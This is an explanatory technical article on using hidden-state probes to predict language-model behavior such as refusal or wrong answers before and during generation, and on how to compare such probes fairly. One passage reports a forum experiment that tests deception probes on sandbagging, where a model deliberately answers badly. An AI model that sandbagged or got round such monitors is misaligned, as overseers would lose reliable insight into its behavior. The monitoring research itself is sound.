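# Probes read before a language model answers and probes read on its generated tokens: how well each predicts behavior

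## What is compared: reading a model before it writes and while it writes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network computes long lists of numbers for each token. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers to predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request or answer incorrectly.

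A pre-generation probe uses only the prompt, before the model has produced any output, while a response-token probe uses tokens that the model has generated. How much better response-token probes predict varies a good deal by behavior, and measuring the difference takes some knowledge of what happens between a user's question and the finished answer.

### From the prompt to the first token

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) uses the example question "What is the capital of Connecticut?" Before a chat model processes such a question, software splits it into tokens and wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of marker tokens that separates the user's words from the model's. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still works by continuing a sequence of tokens. Most templates therefore end with a few tokens that open the assistant's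 turn. Without them, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Templates differ even between models built from the same base model, and some add nothing after the user's message. Models without chat training have no template, so researchers end the prompt with plain text such as "Answer:", which makes the last prompt token a colon.

The model processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass, called the prefill. Each layer updates every token's vector, and the updated vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) mainly studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. Each token in this model has 29 hidden states, counting the initial vector that enters the first layer.

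This makes the last prompt token the natural place for an early reading. Its hidden state can draw on everything in the prompt, and the model computes the first word of the reply from its final-layer state. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, point out that the closing template tokens are identical for every request. The last prompt token is therefore the same after a question about Connecticut as after a request for bomb-making instructions, so any difference between the two hidden states must come from earlier tokens.

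To start writing, the model turns the final-layer state into a score for each token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B). The software then either takes the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random with probabilities computed from the scores (sampling). Suppose the token is "The". It joins the sequence, and the model runs another pass to compute the new token's hidden states, which yield the scores for the next token, "capital". *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) calls this the decode phase, in which every step attends to the prompt and all the text generated so far.

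Once a model has computed a token's hidden states, they don't change as the text grows. Hugging Face's *Caching* gives this as the reason that software can store the results for earlier tokens and reuse them at each step. If a researcher samples ten answers to the Connecticut question, the hidden state at the last prompt token is therefore the same for all ten, and a pre-generation probe gives them all the same score.

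### Training a probe

The recipe is short. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, run a set of prompts through a model, store the hidden states, let the model write its answers, and give each answer a label for the behavior of interest. They then fit a classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state alone. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b)

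Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights with one entry for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the w and b that make the observed labels most probable. The fitted probe needs one dot product per reading, and *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no measurable added delay from it.

There are several ways to label answers. For the Connecticut question, "Hartford" is labeled correct and "New Haven" wrong. Kazei has a language model sort each answer into correct, refusal or wrong. Mishra and colleagues label a reply as a refusal when it contains a phrase from a fixed list. All of these methods produce some wrong labels, and those errors carry over into the probe.

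What a probe measures also depends on the labels it was trained on. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, trained probes on the right answers to yes/no questions about cause and effect, rather than on the answers that the models gave. They then tested 80 questions whose stated facts contradict common sense, for instance in a fictional world where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probes recovered the right answer at least 96.9% of the time on each of eight models, while the models themselves answered correctly between 35% and 52.5% of the time. Both figures come from the last prompt token, in the same pass. Such a probe would be poor at predicting what the model is about to write, because that requires training on labels of the model's behavior.

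Researchers must also choose which layer to probe. Ashok and May found that early layers worked poorly and that whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the dataset. Orgad and colleagues chose the layer for each token position using validation prompts separate from the data used for the final score.

### Scoring a probe

The final score has to come from prompts not used in training. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *ROC and AUC*, a page in Google's machine learning course, describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

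Suppose a probe predicts refusal, and four test prompts come out like this:

| Prompt | What the model did | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| A | refused | 0.9 |
| B | answered | 0.6 |
| C | refused | 0.4 |
| D | answered | 0.2 |

There are four ways to pair a refused prompt with an answered one. A scores above B and D, while C scores above D but below B. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave it unchanged, and an operator can't use even a high AUROC to choose the score that should trigger an alarm.

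Some papers report accuracy instead, which is harder to interpret because a classifier can score well by always guessing the more common outcome. In one of Kazei's tests, the model refused 147 questions and answered 402 wrongly, so a classifier that always guessed "wrong" would reach 73.2% accuracy but have an AUROC of 0.5.

Held-out prompts matter because a hidden state contains so many numbers that a probe can memorize its training set. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of detecting unsupported claims, trained full-size probes on 15,090 examples and reached training AUROCs as high as 0.9995. Test AUROCs were between 0.786 and 0.851. A common way to reduce this problem is to compress the hidden states before fitting the probe. Kazei, with only 784 questions, keeps the 16 directions along which the states vary most.

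### One answer, several places to read

Say that the model replies "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and stops. A probe could read at any of these points:

| Reading position | In the example | What the hidden state can reflect | Names in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | the token that closes the template | the whole prompt, none of the reply | prefill state, token before generating (TBG), end of question |
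| First few response tokens | "The capital" | the prompt and how the reply opens | early or partial generation |
| Answer token | "Hartford" | everything up to and including the answer itself | exact answer token |
| Last response token | "city" | the prompt and the complete reply | answer state, second-last token (SLT) |

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares probes at the token before generation (TBG) and the second-last token (SLT). The probes predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Those at TBG did only slightly worse. The SLT is the last token of the visible answer, because the model then emits a special token that ends the sequence. Orgad and colleagues report results for the last generated token and the one before it separately. Two probes described as using the "last" token may therefore use activations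 from neighboring tokens.

Positions near the start of the answer are also easy to confuse. If an answer begins with "The", the model predicts that word from the hidden state of the last prompt token. The hidden state of "The" exists only after the model has processed the word as input. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, calls its early position the "first generated token" but describes it as a moment when the model has not yet written any content. Comparing results across papers therefore requires knowing which hidden state the researchers stored.

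A probe can also read a prompt at more than one endpoint. Mishra and colleagues tested probes across 15 models at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token, which comes only a few fixed marker tokens later. Readings at the end of the request were largely independent of whether the particular model went on to refuse, while readings at the end of the template followed its refusals. A paper that says only that its probe reads "the prompt" therefore leaves out an important detail, the token position.

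The most informative token to probe depends on the task. Orgad and colleagues define the exact answer tokens as those that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, regardless of what the model writes afterwards. Across most of their datasets and models, a probe for correctness did well right after the prompt, got worse as the reply went on, peaked at the answer token and partly recovered towards the end. For code, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) probes the first token, the first code token, the last code token and the last token. For long answers, *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses the prompt together with the first 16 to 128 generated tokens, and runs a separate test on replies that have not yet stated an answer. Without that test, a probe could score well by detecting an answer already stated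 in the reply.

Researchers can also combine several tokens instead of choosing one, which is called pooling. They can average the hidden states, average the probe's scores, take the highest score, or have the classifier learn a weight for each token. In *Grounding Probes*, where a second model processes existing answers, averaging over the response beat any single position in all 28 combinations of layer and model tested. The second-last token alone gave AUROCs of 0.632 to 0.703, and averaging added at least 0.1. The last prompt token gave about 0.52, hardly better than guessing, as expected for a token that comes before the answer being judged.

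Collecting all these states takes little extra work. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) joins each prompt to the model's existing answer, runs the text through the model once, and saves the hidden states at the last prompt token and the last answer token. Because later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, the prompt token has the same state as before the model wrote anything, apart from small rounding differences. Both probes can also use the same cases and labels, so the difference between their AUROCs is a meaningful gain.

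### What an early reading buys

A pre-generation probe uses activations the model computes anyway, and its result is ready before the first word of the reply. An operator can therefore block a harmful answer before the model writes it, or send a hard question elsewhere without paying for a failed attempt. A probe read at the last response token gives its result only after the operator has paid for the whole answer and, if the text is streamed, after the user has seen it.

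The value of that head start depends on how accurate the early reading is and how much it saves. Alkiek and colleagues built a system that can use the early reading to skip an attempt that looks likely to fail, and the late reading to decide whether to deliver the finished answer. On a device with a single model, where the alternative to a quick answer was slow step-by-step reasoning, their tuning procedure switched off the early check for all three tasks, so the system wrote every quick answer and judged it afterwards. On a server with four sizes of model, where skipping an attempt saved nearly all the resources it would have used, the system skipped the smallest model on most questions.

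Researchers also disagree about what a late reading measures. Kazei prefers the last prompt token because a generated token's state mixes the model's knowledge with what it has already committed to saying. Orgad and colleagues object that a probe on the last prompt token cannot account for the reply, so it misses cases where one sampled answer to a question is right and another is wrong. Kazei's concern is a good reason for caution when measuring a model's knowledge, but the objection from Orgad and colleagues matters more for predicting behavior, because the text already generated is legitimate evidence. Under sampling, a pre-generation probe can at most learn a prompt's propensity, the probability that the behavior occurs over repeated attempts, and this limits how well the probe can score.

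## How much generated tokens can add

A short calculation gives the limit that propensity places on a pre-generation probe. Call the prompt x, and let Y be 1 if a response shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. The prompt's propensity is

p(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | x)

Y also depends on random draws that the software has not yet made, and the prompt contains no information about their outcomes. The best score a pre-generation probe can give is therefore p(x), or any score that ranks the prompts in the same order.

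### The ceiling before the first token

Suppose half the prompts in a test set have a propensity of 0.7, the other half have 0.3, and the model answers each prompt once. Half of all responses then show the behavior. Of those that do, 70% come from the 0.7 prompts. Of those that don't, 30% come from the 0.7 prompts. A probe that knows every propensity exactly would rank a random pair as follows:

| Response with the behavior comes from | Response without it comes from | Chance of this pair | Credit toward AUROC |
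|---|---|---|---|
| a 0.7 prompt | a 0.3 prompt | 0.49 | 1 |
| a 0.7 prompt | a 0.7 prompt | 0.21 | ½ (tie) |
| a 0.3 prompt | a 0.3 prompt | 0.21 | ½ (tie) |
| a 0.3 prompt | a 0.7 prompt | 0.09 | 0 |

The total is 0.49 + 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.70. Apart from luck in a small test set, no pre-generation predictor can exceed this AUROC, however large the classifier or its training set. If the propensities are 0.95 and 0.05 instead, the same sum gives a ceiling of 0.95. A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 would therefore be close to the ceiling on the first set of prompts and far below it on the second.

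### What one token can change

Suppose the model writes one token in response to each prompt in the first set, and this token moves every response to a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05. For each prompt, the probabilities must still average out to the propensity, so about 72% of the responses to a 0.7 prompt move up to 0.95 and 28% drop to 0.05. For a 0.3 prompt, the shares are reversed. Across all prompts, half of the responses are now at 0.95 and half at 0.05, which raises the ceiling from 0.70 to 0.95.

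The general result follows from the law of total variance. Write p_t for the probability of the behavior given the prompt and the first t generated tokens. The best possible predictor has an expected squared error equal to the average of p_t(1 − p_t), and

E[p_t(1 − p_t)] = E[p_{t+1}(1 − p_{t+1})] + E[(p_{t+1} − p_t)²]

The last term can't be negative, so the best predictor's expected error never rises as tokens arrive. In the example it falls from 0.21 to 0.0475. The AUROC ceiling never falls either, because a predictor with more tokens could always ignore the new ones. Both results hold on average, but a single token can still move the predicted probability for a response from 0.95 back to 0.5.

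This guarantee covers a predictor that uses the prompt and all the text so far, whereas a probe on one later token uses only a single vector. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows how much that can matter, using 128 math problems with 256 sampled solutions each from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that reasons at length before it answers. A probe for correctness had an AUROC of 0.849 after four generated tokens, 0.678 after eight, 0.586 after 16 and roughly 0.55 from 32 tokens on. Scoring each solution by how often the model solved the same problem in its other 255 attempts gave an AUROC of 0.981. The problem therefore still predicted the outcome very well, but the probe could recover less and less of that information from later hidden states.

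### Four sources of gain

Response-token probes can beat pre-generation probes for four reasons, and a comparison of two AUROCs doesn't distinguish between them.

Sampling a model's chain of thought resolves some of the uncertainty about whether it will refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured this in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. For each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, they sampled five chains of thought, then five replies to each chain, and a second model scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.212 across all replies to a prompt, but 0.108 across replies that shared a chain of thought. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 0.045 and 0.003. Standard deviations from five replies tend to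 be lower than those from 25 even if the chain has no influence, so these averages overstate the chain's effect.

Individual prompts give firmer evidence. On a prompt asking for instruction in identity theft, the Llama-based model almost always complied when its chain of thought opened with "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" (mean score 0.98 over 15 replies). When it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", all 15 replies were refusals. A probe on the prompt is read before either opening is generated, so it can at best estimate how likely each one is.

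Other outcomes follow from the prompt, but the model has not computed them yet. If a problem needs more steps than one pass through the layers allows, the model has to spread the computation over several generated tokens. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) found indirect evidence of this in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave Qwen3-14B image captions and measured how closely the similarities between its hidden states matched those an image model computed from the pictures. When they inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of the reply, the match rose sharply before the reply had mentioned anything in the scene. The phrase carries no information about the picture, so the rise came from the model's further processing.

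Sometimes the generated text reveals the outcome. If a reply opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't", a probe on those tokens can score well by detecting a refusal that a keyword search would also find. The cues can be subtler for correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tested a probe on 237 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 71% of pairs, while a classifier that used only word frequencies in the same 48 tokens did so in 76%. The probe's accuracy was 76% on pairs in which the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner, but no better than guessing (52%) on the rest, so it had mostly detected how early an answer reached its conclusion.

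Finally, the information may be present before generation in a form that the probe can't easily use. In the caption experiment, the prompt already contained everything the model knew about the picture, yet the match was 0.184 for states averaged over the prompt and 0.410 for states averaged over the reply. Both figures come from the final layer. Wang and colleagues found that prompt tokens do best at intermediate layers, so the choice of layer may account for part of the gap. A more flexible classifier can sometimes recover such information without generation. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve math problems at its highest reasoning setting. Reading only the prompt, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76. However, the network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting the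 model's success rate on competition problems.

### The within-prompt test

Researchers can test whether a probe detects differences between responses by comparing two responses to the same prompt, one that shows the behavior and one that doesn't. A pre-generation probe gives both the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is always 0.5. A response-token probe that does better must be using information from the generated tokens. In the worked example, the token that raises the overall AUROC ceiling to 0.95 also raises the within-prompt ceiling from 0.5 to 0.93.

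The usual AUROC pools these pairs with pairs from different prompts. Bulut writes it as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

Here λ is the share of positive–negative pairs in which both responses come from the same prompt. Many studies collect one response per prompt, which makes λ zero, so their AUROCs can't show whether a probe distinguishes between attempts at the same prompt. Collecting more responses per prompt has a limited effect because most pairs still come from different prompts. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested the gap between the scores of the model's top two candidate tokens as a predictor of correct reasoning. The gap's AUROC was 0.583 within questions and 0.801 between them. Because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions, the pooled AUROC was 0.799, which almost completely hides the weak within-question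 result.

Bulut's probe has the same weakness, but more severely. Its AUROC after four tokens was 0.849 overall but 0.496 within problems, based on the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare. The within-problem AUROC was at chance level at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens. The probe had learned which problems were hard, which a pre-generation probe can also learn.

Probes did pick up some information about individual attempts. Bulut trained a separate probe for each of 22 problems, and three of the probes reached AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. For two of those three problems, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning first. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found a broader effect with ten sampled answers per question. Its probe ranked correct answers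 above incorrect ones to the same question much more often than chance, though less reliably than its overall AUROC suggested. Counting how often each answer recurred among the ten samples worked about as well.

A probe can also fail the within-prompt test because of how it was trained. If the training data differ mostly between prompts, the probe will learn those differences. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of models that refine a whole passage over several rounds, removes them by subtracting each problem's average activation before fitting the probe. It also keeps all attempts at a problem on the same side of the train-test split.

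### Greedy decoding and the choice of labels

Under greedy decoding, the prompt fixes the whole response. Every propensity is therefore 0 or 1, and the ceiling for a pre-generation probe is 1 in principle. The within-prompt test can't be applied, because every response to a given prompt is the same.

Real probes remain well below that ceiling. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's greedy answer to a math problem would be correct, and got AUROCs of 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68 for three models. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) also used greedy answers, but trained their probes on trivia questions. These probes generalized to other factual questions but were close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, no matter how many trivia questions they were trained on.

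Such a gap is unsurprising. The last prompt token's final-layer hidden state determines only the scores for the first output token. Later tokens also depend on the hidden states of the other prompt tokens at every lower layer. To predict whether a long solution will be right, a linear probe would have to find in one vector the result of a calculation the model will carry out over hundreds of forward passes. Wrong labels and a limited number of training prompts lower the probe's score further.

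Greedy decoding is also not fully deterministic in practice. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits, and that order can depend on which other requests the server is processing. When two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding determines which one is chosen. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) ran 150 prompts alone and then in batches of four, and 69.3% of the outputs differed within 128 tokens. In half of the outputs that changed, the first difference came by about the 44th token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds more finely than the usual 16-bit formats, nearly eliminated the variation.

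Responses to the same prompt can differ in wording and still get the same label. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through Llama 3.1 8B five times each with greedy decoding. The five responses were identical for only 73.4% of prompts, but a single response had the majority label for 98.7% of them. In the same test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the responses were identical for only 17.6% of prompts. Some of the apparent changes in label occurred because the language model that Larsen used as a judge sometimes gave different labels to identical text.

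Labels taken from greedy decoding can misdescribe how a model behaves when it runs with sampling. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. Zero is greedy decoding, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at a temperature of 2.0, which is unusually high, on prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still refusals, but between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten attempts. A model's propensity to refuse a prompt therefore depends on the temperature, and a probe trained on greedy labels predicts something slightly different from what users will see.

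Greedy labels are easier to predict for some models and harder for others. In the math tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.84 on greedy outcomes and 0.76 on the majority vote of five samples. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general model of the same size, the probe scored 0.68 on greedy outcomes and 0.85 on the majority vote. A majority vote also discards the difference between a prompt with a propensity of 0.55 and one with 0.95.

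Labels from single samples keep that difference on average, but each label is noisy. A probe trained on enough of them still learns to estimate p(x), though its AUROC on single-sample test labels can't exceed the ceiling. Estimating the ceiling requires sampling each prompt repeatedly. For a prompt with a propensity of 0.7, the standard error of the estimated propensity is about 0.20 after five samples and 0.06 after 50. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Sorting prompts into groups by their estimated rate is riskier than using the rate itself, because a prompt near the cutoff can land on either side from one evaluation to the next, as *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) points out.

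### When a behavior is settled

For a given model and set of prompts, a behavior is settled before the first token if its outcome hardly varies between samples of one prompt and a pre-generation probe predicts it nearly as well as a probe on the full response. Both conditions are necessary. Greedy answers to math problems hardly vary, almost by definition, but a probe on the prompt may still predict them badly. In the worked example with propensities of 0.7 and 0.3, a weak response-token probe could tie with the pre-generation probe at 0.70, even though the outcome is still undetermined when the model starts writing.

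Larsen's data allow a test of the variation requirement. Four models answered each prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and the judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen's stability index is the share of the 20 responses with the most common label. Requests about self-harm had an average index of 0.990, and none of the 15 requests fell below 0.8, Larsen's cutoff for an unstable prompt. These requests are a clear case of low variation, although the category is small and Larsen assigned it by keyword.

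Larsen tested no probes, so that work can't show whether a probe read before generation does as well as a later one. Self-harm requests alone can't show this either, because computing an AUROC requires some prompts that the model answers. Howard and colleagues offer partial evidence, from a broader set of prompts, that the earlier probe does as well. They trained a logistic classifier on the last prompt token to predict greedy refusal. When the classifier was confident that the model would not refuse, their system could skip checking the opening of a greedy reply, and it sorted prompts about as accurately as the version that always checked.

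Requests for copyrighted text are a borderline case. Larsen found an average index of 0.568 across 112 of them, and 89.3% were unstable. Whether a prompt counts as stable depends on the labels. One prompt drew two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven full ones. It looks unstable with three labels, but 18 of the 20 responses agree if the labels are only refusal and non-refusal. Another drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones, so the model's propensity to refuse it is about 0.5, and no probe that reads only the prompt could predict those refusals better than chance. In a test set made up equally of prompts like these two, the highest possible AUROC for predicting refusal before the first token would be about 0.74.

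The cutoff also matters. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising it from 0.70 to 0.90 increases the share of all 876 prompts that count as unstable from 6.2% to 17.6%. Researchers haven't agreed on a cutoff, or on how small a gain must be for the two probes to count as nearly equal, so a claim that a behavior is settled means little without both numbers.

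## Setting up a fair comparison

A gain in AUROC shows the effect of the tokens a probe reads only if the two probes are otherwise identical. A difference in labels, data split, layer, training size or pooling can by itself produce a gap as large as the one a researcher hopes to measure. The order of the steps also matters, because a mistake in the labels or the split affects every later score.

### One set of labels

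The researcher first defines the behavior, has the model generate its own responses, and gives each response one label. The researcher then trains and tests every probe on those labels, regardless of which token position it reads. For example, a probe on the 16th generated token should predict whether the finished response is a refusal, not whether the first 16 tokens look like one.

Changing the labels alone can change a probe's AUROC substantially. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Lugoloobi and colleagues' pre-generation probe had an AUROC 0.17 higher on majority votes than on greedy outcomes. A study that used greedy outcomes for its pre-generation probe and majority votes for its response-token probe could therefore show a gain of that size even if generation added no predictive information.

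Some datasets contain responses written by another model. Their labels describe that model's behavior, so there is little reason to expect a probe on the last prompt token to predict them. The hidden states on the response tokens may also differ from those the probed model produces on its own text. Wang and colleagues ran text by OLMo3-7B-Think through Qwen3-14B and measured how well the averaged hidden states matched the pictures the text described. As the average included more of the text, the match improved and then declined, whereas on Qwen's own text it kept improving. OLMo's states, however, matched the pictures better on Qwen's text than on its own.

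A simple check is to count the positive and negative cases at each probe position. If the counts differ, some responses have dropped out, and the two AUROCs were computed on different test sets.

### Splitting by prompt

A researcher who samples ten responses per prompt has to keep all ten on the same side of the train-test split. If nine are in the training set and the tenth is in the test set, the pre-generation probe is tested on an input it was trained on nine times, each with a label. Response-token states vary from sample to sample, which makes them harder to memorize. A leaky split can therefore inflate the pre-generation probe's score more and hide a real gain from reading generated tokens.

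Different prompts can leak too if they share a subject. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used a dataset with several questions about each scientist. The same probe had an AUROC of 0.904 when questions were split at random and 0.765 when all questions about each scientist stayed on the same side of the split. The effect is often smaller. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found inflation of up to 0.03 for 1,138 questions about 278 financial documents, and in *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) results from the two kinds of split differed by at most 0.003 on all five models. The size of the leak is unknown in advance, so grouping related prompts is the safer default.

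Randomly splitting a dataset built from matched pairs can make a probe's score too low rather than too high. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs in which one example had a conflict between the supplied passage and the model's memory and the other did not. A random split often put the two halves of a pair on opposite sides, so a test example had a near copy in the training set with the opposite label. At one layer the probe was right only 24.4% of the time, where guessing would give about half. Keeping pairs together raised that to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. When the test and training data come from the same source, a score far below chance nearly always points to a fault like this one.

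### Which prompt token to read

The closing template tokens are typically a marker that ends the user's turn, a word or marker that names the assistant, and a line break. A pre-generation probe can read any of them.

The choice of template position often makes little difference. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model prefers. On Gemma-3-27B, probes at the three template positions differed by less than 0.01 in their correlation with the model's preferences, while a probe on activations averaged over the task's own words did visibly worse. On Qwen-3.5-122B, probes at the two later positions did slightly better than the probe at the closing marker.

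The choice of prompt token can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested probes on six models, and on Nemotron3-49B, probes on the last prompt token scored near chance at all but the first few layers. For that model, the researchers also averaged the probe's scores over the whole prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) got about 93% accuracy from the final line break and 99.2% from the last token of the user's text. But its labels described the text itself, marking whether a choice favored the short or the long term. For predicting behavior, the template tokens are probably the better choice, as the refusal tests by Mishra and colleagues suggest.

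Lugoloobi and colleagues use validation data to choose the token position at which to read the probe. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the best position was the marker that closes the user's turn on one math dataset and the token just before the final line break on another. Researchers who tune the position should also report the score at the last prompt token, so that others can compare results.

Errors in building the prompt can ruin any of these readings. A chat template often inserts a start-of-text marker, and software that processes the finished prompt may add a second one. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* had this error on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the probe's AUROC was 0.534. Removing the extra marker changed the AUROC and the choice of layer. A researcher can catch such errors by comparing the token sequence used to extract hidden states with the one the model received when it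 generated the response.

### Which response tokens to read

For probes on generated tokens, the main choice is whether to read a single token or combine several. Wang and colleagues averaged Qwen3-14B's hidden states over 128 generated tokens, and the average matched the pictures better than the state of any single token. It also did better than taking the maximum or using a learned weighting. They then divided the response into thirds and tried 210 ways of weighting the three parts. Blends of early, middle and late tokens did better than any one third alone. The "middle" in their title refers to these blends, and the halfway point of a response did not stand out in their results. Averaging over prompt tokens brought no such improvement.

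That study measured how well hidden states capture the meaning of a caption, which is different from predicting behavior. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment and found that the last token was significantly better than pooling in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse. But the researchers never fitted a probe to all the tokens they pooled over, and they note that intermediate tokens have different averages and spreads. A fair test trains each probe with the same pooling rule used to score it.

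An experiment posted to an online forum shows how much a result can depend on which tokens a probe is pooled over. Its author had trained probes on role-playing dialogues to detect deception and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers badly. The probes tended to score deceptive answers lower than honest ones. To test whether averaging over the whole response was partly responsible, the author fitted one probe on the whole-response average and another on the last four tokens, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The author then used both probes to score 912 sandbagging and honest answers, first as originally written and then rewritten as one fixed sentence that only stated the chosen option.

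| Pooling window | AUROC, original answers | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Correcting a formatting error in the training dialogues reduced the difference only to 0.395. On the original answers, changing the window alone was enough to turn a reversed ranking into one slightly better than chance. The confirmation covers only one small model, which had not written the answers. A score based only on which dataset each question came from had an AUROC of 0.946, so the probes may have picked up on the dataset.

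Averaging over tokens can also hide a signal that occupies only a few of them. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, inserted personal information into about half of 1,100 long documents and trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to find it. A neural-network probe that read an average over the document was right for 72 of 100 test documents. A probe that scored every token and kept the highest scores was right for all 100, as was one that reused the small module that drafts the model's upcoming tokens. *Speculative Probing* presents this as a weakness of last-token probes, but the weaker probe in this test read an average, and it used a different layer from the token-by-token probe. On a second task, spotting user requests that contradict the system's instructions, the weaker probe did read the last token, and it scored 80.2% against 92.9% for the token-by-token probe.

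Both of those tests used text given to the model, so they apply directly to pre-generation probes. If a study compares a probe on one prompt token with a probe pooled over the whole response, part of the response probe's gain may come from pooling. Adding a pre-generation probe that pools over the prompt tokens separates the effect of pooling from the effect of reading the response.

Responses also differ in length, so their halfway points fall at different token counts. A researcher can read a probe at a fixed token count, such as the 16th token, or at a fraction of the response, such as 50%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used both to predict whether a model would write a particular marker. Its best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks when read just before the reasoning began. On one benchmark, a reading four tokens into the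 final reply reached 0.86.

Fixed token counts suit a comparison meant to inform live monitoring, because a response's final length is unknown while it is being generated. Fractions of the response are useful for studying how a signal develops, but their positions depend on that final length. The 50% point may be the 10th token of a refusal and the 400th token of a full answer, so a probe may be able to distinguish the two by position alone.

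Comparing probes at a fixed token count is also difficult because some responses end before that point. If refusals are 30 tokens long and answers are 500, a test at token 64 that drops finished responses includes no refusals. Researchers can keep every case in the test by using the last hidden state of each finished response. They can also report results for only the responses that reach token 64, provided they rescore the pre-generation probe on the same subset.

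Response length can still bias the result. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that hidden states linearly encode how many tokens a response has left, so a probe for a behavior that shortens responses may be predicting length. Taking the maximum score across tokens also tends to give longer responses higher scores. If each token has a 1% chance of a stray high score, independently of the others, a 20-token response has an 18% chance of at least one and a 200-token response has an 87% chance.

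Even the "last token" needs a careful definition. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) strips the end-of-turn marker and any final period so that its probe reads the answer itself. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that finding the exact answer token requires knowing the right answer. A probe's score at that token measures the information available there, but a monitor in use could not always find the token.

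### Layer, classifier and training size

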